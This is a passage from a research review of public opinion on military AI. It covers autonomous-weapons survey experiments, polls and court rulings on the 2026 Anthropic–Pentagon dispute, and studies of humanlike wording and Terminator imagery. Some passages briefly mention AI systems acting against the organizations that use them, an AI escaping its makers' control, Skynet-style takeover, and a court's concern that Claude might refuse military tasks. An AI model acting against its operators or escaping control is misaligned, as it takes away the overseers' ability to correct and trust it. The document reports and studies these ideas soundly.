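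Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three common arguments against automated weapons. Each of 999 Americans read one of five versions of a story about a UN-authorized military operation against insurgents. The commander could send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone, and participants said which they preferred. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target, and in whether military leaders took responsibility for civilian deaths. Because both drones would kill the same insurgents for the same commander, a general dislike of war could not explain a preference for the remote-controlled one.

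Without further information, participants were substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but many switched to it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. A statement that officers would be held responsible had no detectable effect, although 53% of opponents of autonomous weapons in a 2020 Ipsos survey had agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. This null result is weak evidence because only about 200 people read each version, so a comparison between two versions has a margin of error of about 10 points.

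The third argument is that a machine violates human dignity when it decides to kill someone, however accurate it is. In a follow-up survey of the same participants, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found limited evidence that people with this concern were more likely to oppose the weapons. This matters for the future of a ban because better engineering could remove the objection about errors but not the one about dignity. The researchers warn that if most opposition is about errors, the public might eventually demand autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds.

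That shift would probably be slower in practice. Participants read the error rates as facts in a story. A real government would announce that its weapon was more accurate, journalists and campaigners would dispute the figures, and one widely reported mistake could undo years of reassurance. Psychologists have found that people are more tolerant of human errors than of machine errors.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes a similar experiment that the researchers later ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China and reported in 2026. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, although support was higher overall in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect in Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues' *Mind over Metal*.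 This suggests that the frequent use of terrorists as targets in earlier American experiments did not inflate support by much.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Most military AI does not choose whom to kill, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine. Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. Ipsos ran the survey online between January 28 and March 2, 2026, around the time of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military AI and almost entirely before the war in Iran.

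Three of the uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The table gives the average rating for each use. Its last column gives average agreement, also out of 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

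| Country | Supply routes | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack suggestions | Automatic lethal system | "Machines should never decide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
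| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The automatic lethal system had the lowest average rating in every country, but only in the United Kingdom did that average fall below the midpoint. Autonomy by itself hardly bothered people. The average for jamming drones was never more than 0.23 points below the average for evacuation advice, and in some countries it was higher. People objected more to autonomy when the system used lethal force. Having a system carry out attacks rather than suggest them lowered the average by between 0.22 points in Taiwan and 0.65 in Germany.

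In the last two columns, Americans agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet on average they rated a machine that does so slightly above the midpoint. The wording probably explains some of this difference. The statement is a principle about life and death, while the example is a defence system that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield, with no civilians in sight. Jungherr and colleagues expect that ratings of an offensive weapon would have matched people's principles more closely. A campaigner and a defence minister could therefore both quote this survey accurately and give opposite impressions of public opinion.

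The averages may also make military AI look more popular than it is, because they leave out people who said they could not assess a use. In France, 28.5% of respondents chose that answer for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who gave no rating at all tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle and less convinced of AI's benefits. Comparisons between countries are approximate, since their respondents may use the scale differently.

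Jungherr and colleagues then averaged each person's six ratings and tested which attitudes predicted that average, controlling for the other attitudes they had measured and for age, gender and education. Belief in AI's benefits for society was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted the average, though each extra point went with a rating 0.13 points lower for the automatic lethal system.

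People who saw more risk in AI supported military AI slightly more, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would support it less. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support across the six uses, and with 0.15 points more for the automatic lethal system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI because they think it is powerful, and so conclude that their own country can't go without it while others build it. Another possibility is that people who pay attention to AI see both its dangers and its uses.

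A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers regardless of the statement, which would make unrelated attitudes appear to rise together. This habit could also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules supported military AI more, when the researchers had expected them to support it less. Ipsos removed some respondents whose answers were suspiciously fast or uniform, but that check would miss milder cases.

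The study shows that people can be very worried about AI without opposing its use by armies. It doesn't show that warning people about AI makes them favour military AI, because everyone answered the questions once and nobody received a warning. It also can't show which kind of warning would be more likely to do so, because the risk scale combined mass unemployment, political parties manipulating voters, AI taking over decisions about people's lives, and threats to human existence. Someone who worried only about dishonest politicians could have received the same score as someone who worried only about uncontrollable machines.

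### When rivals build the weapons first

A poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology, gives the clearest sign of how a weapons frame can backfire. They surveyed 3,128 American adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 48% opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, while 39% supported it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Strong support roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

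The Axios headline goes further than Gallup's question, which referred to other nations in general. In the nine-country survey, trust in China had no clear link with support for military AI in any country. Distrust of Russia was linked to slightly more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. People in different countries probably have different rivals in mind.

Gallup also appears to have asked the same people both questions. Respondents could see that the second question gave them a reason to change their minds, which may have exaggerated the shift. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In Horowitz's experiment a decade earlier, which avoided that bias through random assignment, support also rose when others were developing the weapons. The result also fits the research on perceived competition that Jungherr and colleagues cite, including *AI on the Battlefield?*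 (2025), a study of 2,500 Americans.

Warnings about automated weapons usually mention someone who might use them. If a speaker warns that a hostile government will soon have swarms of lethal drones, one listener may conclude that the world needs a treaty, and another that their own country needs drones too. Identifying a culprit, as the misuse frame does, therefore doesn't determine which remedy people will favor. Many Americans are ready to conclude that their country needs its own drones, since 87% told Gallup that foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within two decades.

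In August 2025, a few months after the Gallup poll, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that a bipartisan majority favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. People can prefer that no country has these weapons and still refuse to let their own be the only one without them. A treaty changes what rivals are expected to do, while Gallup's second question assumed that rivals had already gone ahead with them.

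Advocates of restraint therefore have reason to pair a warning with a believable way to bind both sides. A message about foreign killer drones that mentions no treaty may mainly help people who want a larger defence budget. A message that explains how countries would check one another's compliance might do better. None of these experiments tested such a message, or whether people respond the same way to a warning about a machine that no government can control. Such a machine would threaten its owner too, which weakens the case for building one first, but people might still trust their own country to build it more safely than a rival would.

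### Misuse or a machine's decision

Some evidence suggests that people dislike the machine's role in the decision. In Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's experiment, the commander, the mission and the enemy were the same for both drones, yet most of the initial aversion was to the autonomous one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 71% of respondents preferred that their own country use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones in a war, and 60% would rather face remotely operated weapons if they were attacked. Fear of what an enemy might do with autonomous weapons can't easily explain the preference about their own country's weapons.

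This concern still differs from the agency frame, because the autonomous drone in these studies pursues the target it was built to find. If people were mainly afraid that it would turn against its owners, a slightly lower rate of mistaken identity should not have reassured so many of them. They seem to have pictured an unreliable tool that no one was checking. A poll on autonomous weapons is therefore a poor measure of how many people worry about misaligned AI.

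Small differences in wording may decide whether people imagine a tool or a decision-maker. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in a mid-March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. Yet in the nine-country survey a few weeks earlier, Americans gave the use of AI to "identify potential targets" an average rating of 4.85 out of 7. Identifying potential targets leaves someone else to choose among them, which selecting targets may not. The gap could also arise because Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone, after news of AI's role in operations in Venezuela and Iran, or because an average rating can't be compared directly with the percentage who support or oppose something.

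In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 52% of Americans surveyed were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is the most direct comparison of the two fears here, but it didn't mention weapons. It also measured which danger people already found more worrying, not which description would change their minds, and the 52% may be harder to alarm further because they are already worried about misuse.

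An experiment could separate objections to misuse from objections to delegation by describing the same weapon and the same deaths to everyone, but varying whether a dictator or a lawful army ordered the attack and whether a soldier or the machine chose the targets. People would mainly be objecting to misuse if the dictator made the larger difference to their answers, and to delegation if the machine's choice did. Another version, in which the weapon attacked people its owner had told it to spare, would come closer to the agency frame. The four-country experiment varied the enemy under attack, but not the person giving the order.

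Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest conclusion is that the public wants a person to approve each killing. Governments can satisfy that demand without changing much. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told senators in May 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). People approved the target at Minab, but the school was still hit. Few Americans know enough to judge how much difference such approval makes. In a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs, which Mother Jones reported in September, only 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

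## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a test of public response

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon barred the company from its contracts. People heard about the dispute in the news, where both sides argued their case, and could respond by switching chatbots. Researchers can therefore compare what people told pollsters with what they did, which survey experiments on autonomous weapons seldom allow.

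### From contract talks to two court rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

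Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a January essay he also warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". His case to the Pentagon combined the risk of error with the risk of misuse by a government, and did not depend on the agency frame's concern that an AI might pursue goals of its own.

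On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Within hours OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The war with Iran began the following day.

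Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation that month, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1.

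The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case requires a bad motive, while the appeals court read the second law as allowing the Pentagon to exclude a supplier whose product might prove unreliable, whatever the supplier's intentions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces.

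On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the September ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

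### The Pentagon's case and the charge of public relations

The Pentagon's main argument is that Anthropic should not decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview on November 20 with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Michael argued that the Pentagon's suppliers build weapons, so a company that forbids the use of its software for weapons development is a risk to them. He also told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

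The appeals court majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had given the refusal little weight because that agency was using the ordinary commercial version. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the company's two restrictions were purely contractual. Her findings seriously weaken the claim that Anthropic might sabotage a military operation, but they don't address the argument about democratic control, which would apply even to a supplier that nobody suspected of sabotage.

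Both sides therefore warned of people misusing power over AI. Anthropic warned about a government that might spy on its own citizens, and the Pentagon about a company that might control the military's tools. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump even used Anthropic's warnings about advanced AI to support the Pentagon in court.

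In a March 2 memo justifying the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own "public relations". Hegseth had already called its refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". The accusation has some support. Amodei published his essay and gave a newspaper interview while the talks were under way, and his company gained customers when they failed. But the two restrictions were older than the dispute, and Hegseth had also argued his side in public. Anthropic also told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, which counts against publicity as its motive. The company could have believed its warning and still profited from it. The public's response is difficult to study because the warning came from a company with a product to sell.

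### What the pollsters asked

Four polls covered the dispute or the issues behind it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned the first from the polling firm Morning Consult and published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Morning Consult conducted the interviews on February 25, before Amodei's public refusal and Trump's post. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, hired the same firm for another poll in March. Rocco (2026) announced the results in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* and noted that two of ARI's leaders had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

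The polling firm Change Research named no sponsor for its *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Quinnipiac University ran its own poll with its schools of business and computing, and the poll's questions on military AI did not mention Anthropic.

| Poll | Sample | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | 1,976 adults | A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
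| ITIF, February 25 | Those aware of the dispute | Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach | 50% | 57% | 39% |
| Rocco, March 6–8 | 2,200 adults | Decisions on lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment | 75% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | Sides with Anthropic / with Hegseth | 47% / 31% | 78% / 4% | 14% / 62% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Opposes / supports the military using AI to select targets | 51% / 36% | 72% / 20% | 27% / 56% |
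| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Opposes / supports military AI surveillance "for security purposes" | 44% / 45% | 60% / 30% | 23% / 61% |

Democrats and Republicans agreed that a human should decide, but disagreed sharply when a question named the people in the dispute. In the ITIF poll, Democrats who knew of the dispute were 18 points more likely than Republicans to call the penalties overreach. Two weeks later, the gap between the parties in the share siding with Anthropic was 64 points. Change Research still wrote that support for Anthropic held "across party lines".

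Trump's attack on the company probably widened the gap, but the two figures don't show by how much because the polls asked different questions. ITIF asked about penalties, while Change Research asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, a member of Trump's cabinet. Change Research also told respondents that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth thought companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions, so each side's supporters heard a reason to stay loyal. Quinnipiac named neither Trump nor Hegseth, but Democrats were still 45 points more likely than Republicans to oppose AI target selection. By then a Republican president was using such systems in a war, so even a neutral question could make respondents think of party. Voters in the Swiss immigration referendum similarly relied on party attachments whatever frame they read.

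There is no clear sign that the dispute made people more insistent on human control. Morning Consult found 79% support for it before the dispute came to a head and 75% afterwards. The second question required only "meaningful human judgment" rather than a human making every final decision, so it might have been expected to attract more agreement. But support was already so high that it had little room to rise, and the different wording rules out a precise comparison.

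Early in the dispute, on February 25, 56% of respondents told Morning Consult that they had heard little or nothing about it, and 12% had heard a lot. Views on AI-controlled weapons were also more mixed than the headline about human control suggests. Only 21% wanted the United States to deploy them, but 71% agreed that it should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies.

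### Downloads, uninstalls and letters

Claude wasn't among the 100 most downloaded iPhone apps in the United States at the end of January. It was in the top 20 in early February, sixth on February 25, and first on February 28, ahead of ChatGPT, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by Market Realist. On February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Negative reviews of ChatGPT also increased.

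Claude's lead lasted a little over a week. ChatGPT returned to first place on March 9, with Claude second (9to5Mac, 2026). Some of the new users may have stayed. Anthropic told CNBC that its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but that figure includes people who joined before the dispute.

Claude's rise also had other causes. TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026) links the first part of it to a Super Bowl advertisement. SocialPeta's *Top Mobile App with Maximum Downloads in March 2026* (2026) credits Claude's growth in March to a new model and a memory feature. ChatGPT's share of daily American users among the seven leading chatbot apps had already been falling, from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, mostly to Google's Gemini, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

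These trends can explain why Claude was already near the top, but not the sudden events of that weekend. Improvements to Claude, for example, would not lead people to leave angry reviews of ChatGPT. The most likely cause of the final jump is the dispute, especially OpenAI's decision to sign a deal as Anthropic lost its own. The number of people who took part is harder to estimate. A chart position only compares an app's recent downloads with those of other apps, and the rise in uninstalls is a percentage of an ordinary day's total, which may be small compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT.

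Some people took more demanding action, though most of them belonged to organized or professional groups. Besides the former officials who wrote to Congress, many groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. People with such different politics could agree that the government should not punish a company for its opinions without agreeing about autonomous weapons. The courts were also not deciding whether machines should be allowed to kill. As MeriTalk points out, Lin left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another company's model. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore not keep AI out of weapons.

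### Whether the weapons explain the response

The surge in Claude installs was real behaviour, but neither it nor the polls show whether weapons or surveillance prompted people to act. The dispute was about both, and they worried people about equally. In the ITIF poll, 54% were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, and 53% about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Quinnipiac found somewhat more opposition to target selection than to surveillance, though the phrase "for security purposes" probably made surveillance sound more acceptable.

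Partisanship is at least as plausible a cause of the reaction as fear of the weapons. Nearly four in five Democrats sided with Anthropic, and some users may have deleted ChatGPT mainly to protest against Trump or Hegseth. Download figures don't include users' politics, so they can't separate the two motives.

The clash between well-known people made the story easier to follow, but it may not have won Anthropic many supporters. Change Research first asked about an unnamed company that didn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. In response, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology, and 23% wanted a compromise. When a second question described Anthropic and Hegseth and offered no compromise, support for the company rose 5 points and support for the military rose 14. The missing compromise option explains some of the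 change, but naming the opponents seems to have pushed people towards one side or the other more than it helped the side warning about weapons.

Switching chatbots was also unusually easy, since it took a few minutes, cost nothing and gave the user a similar product. In the climate experiment across 63 countries, by contrast, messages that changed beliefs did not get people to do more of a tedious task to plant trees. The download figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people would give money or call a legislator to support a treaty on autonomous weapons.

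The dispute is even less useful for comparing misuse with machine agency, because there was no similar public fight over a system that might escape its makers' control. A warning about such a system might alarm people just as much without causing a surge in downloads. Someone who distrusts OpenAI's choice of customers can switch to Anthropic, but someone who fears that no company can control advanced AI has little reason to think switching would help.

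## Describing AI as an agent: wording, images and warnings

Evidence about the fear that AI might act against everyone's wishes comes mainly from experiments and surveys, because there has been no public dispute like Anthropic's to test that fear. These studies cover three ways of presenting AI as an agent, which critics and campaigners often treat as one. A writer can use wording that makes the machine the one that acts, such as "the model decides", add a picture of a robot from a film, or explicitly claim that AI may escape human control.

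Humanlike wording, images and warnings can each appear without the others. "The model decides which film you see next" presents a machine as a decision-maker but suggests no danger, while "people may be unable to switch off future systems" is alarming but uses no humanlike verbs. Only an explicit claim that the risk comes from machine agency counts as the agency frame. Critics of anthropomorphic language worry that wording can suggest a similar idea without anyone having to defend it.

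### Humanlike wording and opinions of AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues tested that worry in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Four groups, totaling 718 people, read neutral explanations of either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The explanations of each technology came in an anthropomorphic version and a plain version with the same content.

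To portray AI in less human terms, the researchers replaced verbs such as "thinks" with verbs such as "processes", or described the AI as a tool that people use. In a passage on language models, for example, "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" became "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them".

The questions yielded thirteen outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether people may lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the data favoured no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen. The result for the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Because the analysis used Bayes factors, these results are better evidence that wording matters little than an ordinary null result would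 be.

The result is less certain for the outcomes closest to the agency frame. Taken alone, the texts about language models gave inconclusive results on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility for harm. The pooled result therefore depends partly on the texts about recommendation systems, which few people expect to escape human control. Sessions also averaged only 38 minutes, so the study can't show what effect years of headlines about thinking machines might have.

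Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, found much the same for trust. They showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, such as two drones or two health apps, with one described in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the one described in humanlike terms in 51% of nearly 5,000 choices.

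Results for some products differed from this average. In the first round, people preferred humanlike descriptions of personal assistants but plain descriptions of drones. When the researchers changed which kind of humanlike language they used for each product, the preference for humanlike assistants remained, but the preference for plainly described drones disappeared. Many participants distrusted both products in a pair and chose the one that could do less damage, so the experiment measured relative trust rather than fear.

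Hou and colleagues' results make it unlikely that one humanlike phrase could produce most of a 39-point gap between two polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected the opposite. In April, the research organization Rethink Priorities found 48% and 31%. It suggested that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can "think for themselves" may have made people imagine hostile machines, but its own poll also offered more answer options.

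### Wording and blame for harm

Critics worry about accountability as well as public fear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases such as "the AI decided" could shift responsibility away from the organizations that design and deploy AI. Research on accidents caused by people makes this plausible. In one experiment, readers blamed a woman more for a fire when told that she "toppled the candle" than when told that "the candle toppled".

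After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether describing AI as an agent changes whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants read about an artwork made either by a human artist using an AI tool or by an AI artist, then rated how responsible each party was. Presenting the AI as an artist increased the responsibility people gave to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and reduced the human artist's share. The pattern was similar whether the work sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law.

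Describing the AI as an agent moved responsibility from the person using it towards the person who built it. This is the opposite of what critics fear, which is that such wording excuses AI companies. However, the two descriptions differed in more than a verb, and readers may have reasonably concluded that the human artist did less work in one story than in the other.

Petersen and Almor (2025) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They told 122 American students about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous cold cure, which put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agentive version Dr. A.I. "made an error", while in the other version a recommendation "was generated" by it. Students with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more in the agentive version. In the statistical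 model, that version was also associated with less blame for the company.

The students' average ratings don't show the second effect. Blame for the company averaged 72 out of 100 in the agentive version and 69 in the other, and blame for the AI was almost the same in both. In the model, the effect of wording could vary with experience, so the estimate may not describe the average student. Only the agentive version described the advice as an error, which could also have influenced blame. These results are weak support for Petersen and Almor's warning that agentive language helps companies avoid accountability.

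Hou and colleagues' larger experiment counts against that warning. Their plain text about recommendation systems repeatedly described companies as using the algorithms to influence people, while the humanlike text described the systems themselves as influencing people. The data still favoured no difference in how much responsibility for harm readers assigned to developers.

Blame may depend more on whether someone handed a task to a machine than on how anyone describes the machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports signs that, after a bad outcome, people judge someone who delegated the task to an artificial agent more leniently than someone who delegated it to a human. Courts face a related problem, because an AI system can't be a defendant or pay compensation.

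In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two fictional cases each, such as a voice-cloning scam or an AI system that deleted a business's data. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again, to see where the blame would go.

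Suppose a juror first gives 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company takes over the AI's share, the company's share rises to 55%. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Jurors may have scaled up the other shares in proportion, which in this example would give the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. But in 27% of verdicts the victim or the user gained more than scaling could explain. Blaming an AI can therefore cost the victim money, because a victim with a larger share of the fault usually receives less compensation.

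Humanlike language is not an obvious cause of this. Jurors who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording of the cases.

### Film images and *The Terminator*

Pictures might frighten people more directly than verbs do. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that randomly assigned 1,936 American adults to one of four text conditions and one of four picture conditions. Participants read a hopeful sentence about AI solving the world's problems, an alarming one about danger and the possible end of humanity, both, or neither. They saw no pictures, everyday voice assistants, personal robots, or film villains (Ultron from the *Avengers* series, and a robot and the Skynet logo from *The Terminator*).

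Pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI, but text made a small one. On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one, though neither differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither. Pictures mattered in combination with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the alarming sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw voice assistants with the hopeful one. With sixteen combinations of about 120 people each, the gap between the highest and lowest averages probably exaggerates the usual effect.

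Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture until they read a sentence with a similar meaning. All participants also read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", so nobody saw the pictures without some agentive wording. The experiment did not isolate the agency frame, because the alarming sentence left open whether people or machines would end humanity.

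The finding bears on an old argument about whether people who warn about AI should accept comparisons with *The Terminator*. In the film, a military AI system called Skynet starts a nuclear war and uses humanlike robots to hunt the survivors. Defenders of the comparison point out that Skynet is a misaligned system, so it is closer to what they fear than a tobacco company is. The film also gives listeners something to picture, and a speaker can quickly add that the time travel and metal skeletons are fiction.

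Opponents think the comparison makes a serious concern look silly, especially to engineers and officials. They also think it misleads viewers, who may conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies and that a program on a server is harmless. Viewers may also conclude that people could defeat the machines in battle, as the film's heroes do, though there might never be a battle if the system were far more capable than people.

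The film's image of a metal soldier with a gun may also draw listeners' attention away from misalignment. Because the soldier looks like an autonomous weapon, they may respond by supporting a ban on such weapons, which would do little about a system like Skynet before it had weapons. Bingaman and colleagues' results suggest that the image needs explaining anyway. The researchers did not compare the film with other analogies, so whether it helps or harms a well-explained warning is still a matter of opinion.

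### Explicit warnings

Hou and colleagues included a fifth text, called "Doomsday", to check that a single session could change opinions at all. It combined a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, Anthropic's research on AI systems that act against the organizations using them, and excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

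The 97 people who read it became much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37 to 1. The data favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers. The results on loss of control were inconclusive.

A change in the questions may explain that last result, which is surprising for such an alarming text. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked about control in different ways before and after the reading. Participants first judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and later judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Average agreement fell in all five groups, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale after the Doomsday text and by 0.29 to 0.75 points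 after the others. The smaller fall after the Doomsday text hints that the warning did raise concern about control. The questions on safety testing also changed. The result on AI's effect on society is therefore the firmest, because that question stayed the same.

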